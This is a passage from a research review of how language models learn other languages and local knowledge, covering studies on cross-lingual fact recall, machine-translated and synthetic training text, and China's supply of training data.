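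The experiments by Elhady and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training on Basque alone damaged the model's ability to find the largest number in a list, a skill unrelated to Basque. Some of the parameters that changed to fit Basque text must therefore also have been used for that skill. After 100 steps of training on Basque alone, the model's parameters had moved seven times as far from their original values as they had when the training data included English. After 1,000 steps, they had moved 15 times as far.

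But similar representations don't prove that a model uses the same ones when it answers a question in Basque and in English. BERT is also much smaller than current models and learned to fill in hidden words rather than to write. Measurements by Longpre, Cao and their colleagues show that languages don't share everything, since the script matters and a Spanish token is worth much less to a Basque model than a Basque token. A model that has learned a fact from English text also sometimes fails to recall it in another language.

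## What is learned only from native-language text?

A model can learn mathematics and programming mostly from English text and then use them in Japanese. Its knowledge of Japan and its ability to write Japanese depend much more on Japanese text. The broadest evidence for this is *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024), which compared 35 models on 19 tests in Japanese and English.

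### A Japanese factor

Some of the models were English or multilingual, and others were Japanese models trained from scratch or adapted from English ones. The researchers first calculated the correlation between scores on each pair of tests across the models. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Between the English and Japanese versions of a test, the correlation was 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for arithmetic and 0.98 for code. Scores on NIILC, a set of questions based on Japanese Wikipedia, correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests.

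Nineteen tests are too many to interpret one by one, so the team used principal component analysis, which condenses many scores into a few underlying factors:

1. Rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This is the first component.
3. Find the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences and is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

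The first component accounted for 65.2% of the variation and gave similar weight to most tests, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second accounted for 15.4% and gave most of its weight to two sets of questions about Japan and to translation from English into Japanese. NIILC scores differed by about 40 percentage points between the models with the lowest and highest values on this Japanese factor.

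Saito and colleagues then estimated how much computation was used to train each model on each language by multiplying the model's number of parameters by its training tokens in that language. General ability had a correlation of 0.916 with computation on English. The Japanese factor had a correlation of 0.779 with computation on Japanese and only 0.164 with computation on English.

The team observed finished models and didn't vary the training text, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, companies that use more Japanese text may also clean it better. Model size is a less likely explanation, because it is also part of the English figure, which hardly predicted the Japanese factor. The adapted models inherit a lot from the same few English originals, but the same factors appeared when the researchers used only 20 models trained from scratch.

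In that smaller group, translation into Japanese had a weight of 0.54 on the Japanese factor and 0.03 on general ability. Translation into English had about equal weights on both (0.25 and 0.23). A model that has to write Japanese therefore seems to need Japanese text more than one that only has to understand it.

The Japanese tests of academic subjects, arithmetic and code are largely translations of the English ones, so the high correlations for these subjects don't show whether a model trained on English would pass an exam written for Japanese schools.

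### Deleting facts from Persian text

A more direct way to test the claim about facts is to remove them from the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a small English model of 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They chose 500 facts, such as Einstein's death in Princeton, and trained several versions of the model with different sentences removed from the Persian text. They then tested whether each version could pick the right answer from five similar options in Persian.

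| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Full collection | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% |

Removing random text didn't lower accuracy, so the drop to 32.4% came from losing the facts, not from having less Persian. The version that scored 32.4% still answered 51.6% of the questions correctly in English. It contained many of the facts but usually couldn't use them in Persian.

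Results were worst for facts about Persian subjects. Of the facts that this version got right in English, it also got 41.5% of the general ones right in Persian, but only 25.0% of the Persian ones, which is no better than the model trained on no Persian text. Persian subjects were well covered in the Persian collection, where the typical one appeared about 40,000 times, slightly more often than the typical general subject. In the English collection, the typical Persian subject appeared only 284 times, compared with 196,000 for the typical general subject.

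The result fits the Japanese pattern, though it may exaggerate that pattern for bigger models. Persian also shares no letters with English, so a model can't use spelling to match a name across the two languages.

### Recalling a fact in another language

Testing frontier models is harder, since outsiders can't remove anything from their training data. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia as a guide to what the models had probably read. They took articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions about them and translated the questions into the other 11. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is easy to find in German, but little is written about him in other languages. The test has 384 questions, which the models must answer from memory.

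In early 2025, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, retained 65.0% of its correct answers when the questions were asked in another language. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues later ran the test on 20 models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (2026). The table shows the results for five of them. "Home language" means the language of the original article.

| Model | Correct in the home language | Correct in other languages |
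|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 27.8% | 25.4% |

Asking a question outside its home language lowers these models' scores by 2 to 10 points. They lose far more points on questions they can't answer even in the home language, where Opus 4.7 fails on 44.5% of the questions. Smaller models lose few points between languages, partly because they have learned few of these facts in the first place.

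Academic skills carry over much better. On a short version of MMLU-ProX, Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better in other languages than in English. Bajpai and colleagues also estimated how much of a model's success in the home language carries over to others. When they grouped the models by the date of their training data, the typical figure rose from 73% to 88% on the short MMLU-ProX and from 65% to 75% on ECLeKTic. They describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled because grouping the models differently showed almost none.

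Models recall facts across languages more easily when the languages share a script. Averaged over all the models, 79% of the success on ECLeKTic carried over between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different scripts. There was no such advantage on the mathematics and academic tests, probably because ECLeKTic contains many names, which look the same in Portuguese and Spanish but different in Japanese.

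### Questions written locally

Exams translated from English measure little local knowledge. For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages. They based the questions on popular Wikipedia pages about subjects much better known locally than abroad, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did best among the 11 models tested, with an average score of 34.4%. Its scores in its best and worst languages were 34.8 points apart. The models date from early 2025, and only exact matches with a listed answer counted as correct, so the scores understate how many of the questions current models can answer.

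The researchers also had people translate the local questions into English. Although the models were generally stronger in English, they usually did better on these questions in the local language, by 6.1 points for Gemini and 3.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the questions they answered correctly in at least one language, even the best models answered fewer than half correctly in both. By contrast, the Bengali, Hindi and Urdu questions became easier in English relative to those in other languages, which suggests that the models knew some of the facts but had trouble with the language.

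Scores on translated English questions can be a poor guide to local knowledge. In MultiLoKo, the same model's scores on translated and local questions in the same language differed by as much as 22 points. But MultiLoKo can't rank languages precisely. Tagalog came second, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were easier.

Romanou and colleagues created INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. According to Saito and colleagues, they also found that multilingual models struggle with cultural questions, especially in languages missing from the models' pretraining data.

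### Missing knowledge or failed retrieval?

A wrong answer in Korean about a German actor could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but can't retrieve it in Korean. The difference matters to a national developer because more text is the obvious way to add missing knowledge, while better prompting or training might help the model retrieve what it already learned.

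In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that retrieval is the main problem when a model does worse in a second language. In one example, they ask Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It reliably gives the right year, 1992, in Hindi. In other languages its answers vary but cluster around 1992. If the model had no access to the fact in those languages, its guesses should be scattered over centuries.

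One study had five models answer each question ten times and compared the average answers across languages. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the averages in the second language were no longer distinguishable from those in the home language. Combining several answers also raised by up to 12 percentage points the share of correct answers that carried over between languages. However, the 90% figure measures agreement between languages, so it includes questions that a model gets wrong in every language.

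*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the language a model reasons in can recover facts. On the ECLeKTic benchmark, reasoning in the language of the question raised scores by 6 points over answering directly, and reasoning in English raised them by 9. The gain was 15 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language itself. This worked slightly better than telling the model the right language (53.1% against 51.0%). The model received no new information, so it must already have held the facts it recovered.

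In a second test, the same method raised scores by 16 points on facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 of the test's languages. A model may therefore fail to retrieve a fact in Polish even if its training data included that fact in Polish.

These results explain much of the gap between languages, but not why a model also fails in the home language. Better retrieval could recover some of those answers, but not facts that the training text mentioned too rarely for the model to learn, as seems to have happened with many of the Persian subjects in English.

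### How much does web search help?

A model that can search the web doesn't need to remember a tax deadline. Goldman and colleagues tested the ideal case of search by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the Wikipedia text that contained the answer. The share of questions it answered correctly in both the home language and a second language rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that recall without search has become less important in practice.

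Search also needs much less text than training does. In the Persian experiment, facts whose subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English transferred at a rate barely above chance. With search, one page can be enough if the search engine finds it and it is accurate.

Real searches return several pages, some in other languages. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The questions were about events after each model's training data ended. When only the non-English article contained the answer, the five larger commercial models found it about equally well whether the question was in English or in the article's language. The three older open models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English.

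The researchers then altered the English articles to contradict the foreign-language ones. The models now tended to follow whichever article was in the language of the question, so the same question asked in Korean and in English could get different answers from the same two sources. Extra training reduced this preference by up to 61.5%.

Search can't find what is missing from the open web, such as newspapers that exist only in library archives. It also helps less when a model doesn't search for the relevant details. A model writing a story set in Gdańsk in 1980 can look up the date of a strike, but it may not look up what people were queuing for. Looking up facts also doesn't teach a model to inflect Polish nouns.

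### Who writes the text

Native-language text also teaches a model its writers' opinions, and in some languages the state writes or controls much of that text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces the state's influence on models through six studies, five of them about China.

The project page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* describes a search for state media in CulturaX, an open training collection with 189 million Chinese documents. A program compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

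The program matched 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

The second study showed that commercial models had probably been trained on such text. When given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models reproduced the next ten in 3% to almost 10% of cases.

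To test how this text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese. After it trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. After training on scripted news, the model described China as a democracy instead of an autocracy.

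The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of each question. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. When another model judged the answers, the difference was greater for larger models, with 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real users had asked.

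The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English.

The Llama experiment is the only one of the six studies that shows cause and effect, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. The differences between Chinese and English answers could partly reflect what ordinary Chinese writers think, or what they dare to publish. But the scripted articles had a stronger effect than other news on the same subjects, which is hard to explain by language alone. The models in the main experiments are now old, though Waight and colleagues report replicating three of the studies with the newest models at publication.

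Some researchers expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little training text and few speakers abroad. By that reasoning, a government could shape what models write in Turkmen with far less text than it would need in Spanish. A developer who gathers all the Turkmen on the web could end up with a fluent model that repeats the government's views.

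In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that non-political text from public health agencies affects models' answers in the same way. A government that publishes its tax rules on free, clearly written pages may therefore teach them to future models, including ones built abroad.

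## Can translated and machine-written text fill the gap?

Developers who can't find enough text in a language can use machines to translate or generate more. In tests of general ability, models trained on such text often match or beat models trained on natural web text, but they do worse with idioms and local knowledge. The method also requires a translator or language model that already works well in the language, and most of the languages with the least text lack one.

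### Four ways to make text

The most direct method is to translate English text. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with about 100 billion tokens of English web pages chosen for their educational value. They split each page into sentences, translated them one at a time with a small translation model called NLLB-200, and rejoined the translations in order. Translating into each of the nine languages took at most a week on a single graphics chip.

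Translating sentence by sentence loses context. In "I bought a table. It was cheap", the French for "it" must be *elle*, because *table* is feminine, but a program given only the second sentence can't determine the gender. A large language model can translate whole passages, but at a much higher cost.

Developers can also rewrite text that already exists in the language. For example, they give a model a Polish web page, ask it to turn the page into an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers, discard the bad results and train on the rest. Rewriting can make a messy page readable and state the same fact in several ways, but it adds no new facts. It preserves local facts if the model copies them correctly.

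To generate new text, developers write a prompt that sets the topic, style and intended reader. They often include a seed document, an existing page that supplies the subject matter. Anything the model adds to the seed, including mistakes, comes from what it learned in training. A model trained on a stronger model's writing also gains some of the stronger model's abilities, which is a form of distillation. Developers now generate training text on a huge scale. Solar Open's training data, for example, includes 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens.

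Finally, a program can convert text into another script. Serbian has a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet, and a simple table of letters converts one into the other. Converting Urdu into the script used for Hindi is harder, because Urdu spelling leaves out most short vowels and the program has to guess them. Conversion adds no content, but it might help a model apply what it learns from one language to another. Longpre and colleagues found less interference between languages that share a script, though they compared languages in their usual scripts, not converted text.

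### Training on translations

Wang and colleagues trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1.5 trillion tokens from their translations and the English originals. It averaged 43.8% on tests of reasoning and common sense in the nine languages. Meta's Llama 3.2, which is about the same size but was trained on 9 trillion tokens, averaged 40.4%.

Most of those tests come from English originals. TransWebLLM did much worse on French grammar and vocabulary, and on questions Indonesians wrote about everyday life in their culture. Wang and colleagues then trained it on another 90 billion tokens. Half of these were natural web text, divided equally among ten languages, so each language had only about 4.5 billion tokens of natural text.

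| Test | Translations only | After adding natural text | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, nine languages | 43.8 | 44.8 | 43.8 |
| French grammar | 67.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| French vocabulary | 63.0 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Indonesian everyday life | 48.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |

A small amount of natural text therefore made little difference to reasoning but a large difference to language and local knowledge. However, the French tests are short. Their scores are consistent with 119 questions per test, so the gain is only seven questions in grammar and sixteen in vocabulary. The Indonesian questions offer two answers, so the first score is no better than guessing.

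TransWebLLM also scored at the level of guessing on Global-MMLU, with 25.7%. It did no better in English, so poor translation can't be the reason. Its score rose to 32.3% after more training that included synthetic multiple-choice questions, code and question-answer pairs. The slightly larger Qwen2.5 scored 47.3%.

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) compared translated and natural text more directly. They translated about 100 billion tokens of good English web text into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. Their dataset has 182 times as much Maltese and 153 times as much Irish as HPLT 3.0. They used small translation models for all 36 languages. For some of the larger languages, they also used language models with 9 and 72 billion parameters, which took 3.1 million hours of chip time.

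They then trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each of either translations or natural text from HPLT 2.0. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the final score of those trained on natural text, and they finished about 15% ahead. In Swedish, the cheap translator worked as well as the expensive ones.

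In Norwegian, models trained on natural text did better overall, but not on every test. They were better throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from NRK, the public broadcaster. Late in training, models whose training data included translations did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and science.

### Translated text first, natural text second

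A developer with some natural text can combine it with translations. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) trained models in Indonesian and Tamil on natural text alone, on translations alone, and on translations followed by a smaller amount of natural text. The table shows scores for their largest models, with 774 million parameters.

| Test | Natural only | Translated only | Translated, then natural |
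|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Indonesian logical inference | 56.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Indonesian toxic language | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

The Indonesian model in the last column was trained on 1 billion natural tokens, compared with 4.3 billion for the model trained on natural text alone. It was better at inference, slightly worse at grammar, and clearly worse at recognising toxic messages, probably because what counts as an insult depends on local usage.

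The models that started on translations also predicted natural text better than models trained on the same amount of natural text alone. But they had trained on more text in total. Training on a small collection about four times is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, so repeating the natural text might have closed some of the gap without any translation.

Simplifying the English to make it easier to translate made the models worse at predicting natural text. Velasco and Roque think the text lost too much variety. Translation also seems to work for Indian languages other than Tamil. Velasco and Roque cite Doshi and colleagues, who found translated text competitive with natural text, although the models those researchers trained from scratch had at most 85 million parameters.

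### Is it the translation or the English source?

Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that they translated carefully selected English pages but compared the result with much less strictly filtered web text. The whole advantage could therefore come from the better source text.

An experiment at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, supports this explanation. In *ÜberWeb*, Carranza, Mentzer, Monti and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, pairing English with Hindi, Bengali or Arabic. Adding translations of random English pages to the natural text hardly helped. Scores rose by an average of 5.1%, enough to turn a score of 40 into 42, when the added translations were of pages that a program had rated highly.

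The company got better results still when it filtered pages, selected them by content and rewrote them, using methods and models chosen for each language. The team tested this full treatment in 13 languages, each mixed half and half with English. Treating only the English half raised scores in the other language by 3.9% on average. Every language except Bengali improved, and the gains were larger in Spanish, French and German than in Hindi and Arabic. Treating both halves raised scores by 16.9%.

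Carranza and colleagues didn't test rewriting separately, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from machine-written text and how much from removing bad pages. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, and its three tests in other languages mostly measure general ability.

Even so, the amounts are encouraging for national developers. The team later trained models on a trillion tokens, including about 6 billion in each of the 13 languages. These models matched open models trained with 4 to 10 times as much computing power. Six billion tokens is only about twice the Basque text in HPLT 3.0. But the team could select its text from a much larger supply, which for Spanish was over 350 billion tokens, and a Basque developer can't be as selective.

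### KORMo: a model built on synthetic Korean

*KORMo* (2025) describes a 10.8-billion-parameter model that researchers at KAIST and SeoulTech, two South Korean universities, trained from scratch in English and Korean. By their count, 68.74% of the Korean training text was synthetic. Korean made up about 5% of all the training text.

The team began with more than a trillion tokens of Korean web text from overlapping collections. Removing duplicates eliminated about 70% of it, and 42.5 billion tokens remained after all the filtering. Strict cleaning therefore caused part of the shortage. In tests with small models, the stricter deduplication method raised the average Korean score by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

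The team added five synthetic datasets to this, totaling 97 billion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 models generated three of them and OpenAI's GPT-OSS generated two, mostly from English seed documents. Some prompts were in Korean, and others were in English with an instruction to answer in Korean. The team also specified Korean settings in prompts so that the text wouldn't simply describe American life in Korean.

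Before the main run, the researchers tested whether synthetic text makes training unstable. They trained one model with 1.3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text and another on the same amount of synthetic text. The synthetic text caused no extra jumps in the loss. With the best settings, the web model averaged 44.5% across nine scores and the synthetic model averaged 45.7%.

Both models trained only on English. A model very proficient in English produced the synthetic text by rewriting good English pages. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model writes in Korean, where it is likely to make more mistakes, or whether those mistakes build up over a long run. The team also trained small models on 4 billion tokens of each Korean set, and most did better than models trained on Korean web text. But these runs were short, and the team didn't train a second full-size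 model on natural Korean alone for comparison.

The tokenizer experiments suggest that machine-written Korean differs more from web Korean than machine-written English does from web English. The team built tokenizers from various mixtures of web and synthetic text and measured how many bytes of text fitted into each token. A mixture with about 40% web text compressed English web text well, but Korean needed about 80% web text for comparable compression.

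The researchers nevertheless chose a tokenizer built from synthetic text and code, with no crawled pages. Small models using it averaged 39.4% on Korean tests, compared with 36.9% for those using Llama's tokenizer. The chosen tokenizer also contained less rubbish, whereas one built partly from web text had dozens of tokens taken from advertisements for escort services and online casinos.

The table compares the finished model with others before any of them were trained to follow instructions. Kanana is also a Korean model, and HAERAE tests knowledge of Korean language and culture.

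| | KORMo, 10.8B | Kanana 1.5, 8B | Qwen3, 8B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 2.9 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 36 trillion | 12 trillion |
| English average | 64.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.7 |
| Korean average | 58.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| HAERAE | 68.3 | 80.8 | 67.2 | 74.3 |
| Korean clinical questions | 77.3 | 65.8 | 80.0 | 77.2 |

These are good results for so little training. KORMo trails Kanana most on HAERAE but is well ahead on the clinical questions. We would expect this if synthetic text conveys general knowledge better than local knowledge, though the two models differ in many other ways. Some skills also carried over badly from English. A version of KORMo trained on long documents found a sentence hidden in a long text 99% of the time in English but only 69% in Korean.

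After instruction training, KORMo scored 8.54 out of 10 for Korean conversation, about the same as Gemma 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the conversations, and a human reader might have noticed faults it missed. KORMo's success depended on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which could already write usable Korean. A country can use this method only after someone else has built a model that is fairly good in its language.

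### Does it still sound natural?

Translated text tends to use fewer different words than native text and to follow the structure of the original language. Linguists call this translationese. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) studied its effect on models in English, which has the best tests, using web text that a Google model had translated from 24 languages. In samples of equal size, the native English had about 836,000 different words and the translations had between 351,000 and 611,000.

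Kunz trained models with 125 million parameters on each kind of text. A model trained on a gigabyte of native English reached a perplexity of 15.3 on English web pages. The best model trained on translated text, which came from Swedish, reached 21.0. Part of this gap is probably due to subject matter, since Swedish websites cover different topics and the native model's training text came from the same collection as the test pages. The gap in grammar was smaller. The native model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the model trained on translations from Swedish and 70.9% for the one trained on translations from Arabic.

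People may notice differences in fluency that automatic tests miss. Idahl and colleagues had a language model judge which of two models continued a sentence more fluently, and models trained on translations showed no disadvantage. When people made the same kind of comparison in six languages, they preferred the models trained on natural text in all but Norwegian Bokmål. This evidence is weak because there were only 482 human judgments, about half of them in Swedish, but it is a reason not to rely on a language model to judge fluency.

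The French vocabulary and Tamil grammar scores suggest that unnatural phrasing is fairly easy to repair. Foreign assumptions are harder to remove. An American web page may give the tax filing deadline as 15 April. A perfect Polish translation of that page would train a Polish model on the wrong deadline, and no grammar test would detect the error. Prompting for a Polish setting helps only if the model writing the text can supply the Polish rule.

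### Model collapse

The KORMo team's first attempt at the second stage of pretraining failed. One Qwen3 model had written all the synthetic Korean, as a single dataset. Scores became unstable in both languages, and the Korean score fell to its level from early in the first stage. Training went smoothly when the team used synthetic text made with several models, kinds of seed document and styles of prompt.

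*KORMo* interprets the failure as model collapse. The term usually describes what happens over several generations when models train on text written by earlier models. Suppose a word occurs in one in a million sentences, and a model uses it at the same rate. If the model writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears, and the next model will then never learn it. Over time, rare words, names and facts disappear.

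KORMo's failure happened in one generation, so this explanation fits it poorly. The failed run may also have repeated its text, because the single set had only 33 billion tokens, while the successful run used about 100 billion Korean tokens at that stage. Since the team changed the models, seeds and prompts together, it isn't clear which change solved the problem. Using more than one model is still sensible, because a developer who relies on a single model copies all of its quirks.

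The usual remedy for collapse over generations is to keep the original human text in the training mixture, so that rare words survive. This is harder in small languages. Kunz cites research showing that much of their web text is already machine-translated, so a collection that looks human-written may not be. Idahl and colleagues warn that their translations could end up in future web crawls and then in the training data of new translation models. They labelled the collection as synthetic, but the label is easily lost when people copy the text.

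### Why the smallest languages gain least

The quality of synthetic text depends on the system that produces it. In Kunz's experiment, translation quality strongly predicted how well the small models learned English, with a correlation of −0.84 between translation quality and perplexity. Tests by Burkert and colleagues showed that machine translation is worst in the languages that most need more text. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues considered it practically impossible to generate large amounts of Welsh text with a language model, because hardly any model supported Welsh well. Newer models are much better in small languages, so this limit is easing.

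Welsh also shows that machine translation can work for a language with a small web share. TransWebLLM beat every other model tested in Welsh, by 1.6 points, and in Swahili, by 3.8. The other models were probably trained on little text in either language, while NLLB-200 could translate into both. Translated text may therefore help most in languages that have little web text but a decent translator, such as Welsh or Maltese.

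Even a bad translator can be useful if there is natural text to correct its mistakes. The Tamil translator that Velasco and Roque used scored 4.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. Their Tamil models still did well after training on 2.5 billion tokens of natural Tamil. That amount would be most of the Basque text in HPLT 3.0, and many languages have only a few million tokens.

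Mistakes are also harder to find in a language with few tests and few available readers. Idahl and colleagues chose their translators using seven European languages with plenty of text, where one native speaker per language read ten documents. They haven't verified that their translations help in the languages that gained the most text.

None of these methods can supply local facts that nobody has written down. English text does contain some local facts, but it mentions them too rarely for translation to fill the gap. The English collection that Oji and colleagues used mentioned the typical Persian subject so rarely that translating all of it into Persian would increase the subject's mentions in the Persian text by less than 1%.

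Rewriting existing text is more promising for local knowledge. If a town archive has one page about a flood in 1934, a model can restate it in a hundred ways, which may help a new model learn a fact that would otherwise appear only once in its training data. But somebody has to find and scan the page first, because without it a model can only make up details about the flood.

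## How short of text are Chinese developers?

W3Techs counts only 1.3% of websites as Chinese, a smaller share than Polish has, yet Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models. The largest of these companies seem to have trillions of tokens of Chinese text. The text they lack is mostly in books, journals, company records and closed apps. It would probably improve a model's knowledge of China more than its mathematics or programming.

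### The warnings

In August 2026, The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* warned that China was running out of good Chinese training text, and that this could hold its developers back as much as the shortage of chips. It cited W3Techs' estimate that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the web. Wang and Zhi (2024), two researchers at a state institute, had already used the same figure in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* to explain part of the gap between Chinese and American models. That figure is weak evidence, because other counts put Chinese at up to 19% of the web.

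The complaints about particular kinds of text are more convincing. Xiong and Liu (2026) write in *人工智能与语料库协同构建中国自主知识体系* that Chinese encyclopedias, science books and academic journals are hard to find in training collections, and they blame a conflict between copyright and data sharing. According to The Next Web, Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the authorities to digitise historical archives, ancient manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects. Wang writes in a People's Daily article, *大模型如何更懂“中国话”*, that much of the existing Chinese data is repetitive and little of it is good. In medical records, for example, one hospital may write only "fever" where another writes "fever of 38.5 degrees, with a cough for two days".

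Much of this text exists, but developers can't access it. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences released a science collection called AoCang. Zhao (2026) reports in *中国科学院建科技语料“粮仓”，给AI喂“好粮”* that it draws on 150 million papers, 120 million patents and 5 million science and technology books. If a paper averages 8,000 tokens and a book 150,000 (both rough guesses), the papers would come to 1.2 trillion tokens and the books to 750 billion. Some of the papers are probably in English, but the collection could still add a lot to the Chinese text that developers already have. The Academy was only starting to arrange supplies for general models such as ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen.

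Getting permission to use the text is the harder problem. When the Academy's library founded an alliance of 50 institutions to build such collections, Academy official Lu Fangjun said that valuable scientific material was still scattered and that licensing arrangements needed work. Another official, Li Mengli, said that cooperation would mean dividing the benefits differently, according to Guangming Daily's *大模型要“读懂”科学需要怎样的科技语料？* (2026).

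The Next Web reports that the biggest apps, WeChat and Douyin, also don't share data with outside developers, who have to use poorer sources. This shuts out DeepSeek. But Tencent, which owns WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, both build language models and may be able to train them on posts from their own apps.

Some publishers are also resisting the use of their books to train AI. In a new translation, Huaxia Publishing House printed a notice that forbids training AI on the book and threatens legal action. This one notice doesn't show how many books are off limits. American developers face copyright disputes too. Anthropic made up for a lack of digital copies by buying millions of printed books and destroying them while scanning them.

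Many of the people giving these warnings want government funding for something. Zhang Xianghong, who sits on a national committee of data experts, argues that the supply of public text is weakening and that private data remains inaccessible. Huanqiu's *大力发展数据工厂 为人工智能提供充足“燃料”* (2026) reports his proposed remedy, a network of "data factories". He may be right, but his advocacy is a reason to look for evidence from the developers themselves.

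### The plan for 2028

On 8 June 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of China's data policy, released a plan to increase the supply of training data by the end of 2028. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) lists manufacturing, farming, energy, finance and healthcare among the sectors the plan covers. The Next Web presents the plan as a response to the shortage of Chinese text, but its main purpose seems to be different.

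The April draft, the National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), covers data from particular industries, including images, audio, video and sensor readings as well as text. It emphasizes data for robots, which need records of physical movement. It calls for experts to label data, for synthetic data where real data is expensive to collect, and for public bodies and AI companies to budget for buying data. The target for 2028 is vague, only "a number of" good datasets, so it will be hard to tell whether China has met it.

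The draft proposes to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright", which could give developers much more text because they might be able to train on books without each publisher's consent. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) reports that the released version includes rules on data rights, but the effect on publishers will depend on how regulators write them.

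The official totals don't show how much text there is either. China had about 120,000 high-quality datasets by the end of June 2026, totaling 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). The total a year earlier was 400 petabytes. But text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, a training set of 20 trillion tokens fills only 80 terabytes, and the official volume is almost 20,000 times that. Nearly all of it must be something other than distinct text for language models.

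The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which does consist of web text, is much smaller. A Chinese cybersecurity association released version 4.0 in September 2026. It contains 120 gigabytes, according to TMTPost's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，数据量120GB* (2026). At three bytes per character, that is at most 40 billion characters, or about 25 billion tokens if a token covers about one and a half characters. A developer training on 20 trillion tokens would get about 0.1% of them from this corpus. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, sees political control as one purpose of such curated collections, besides improving models' Chinese.

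### Is most of the training text Chinese?

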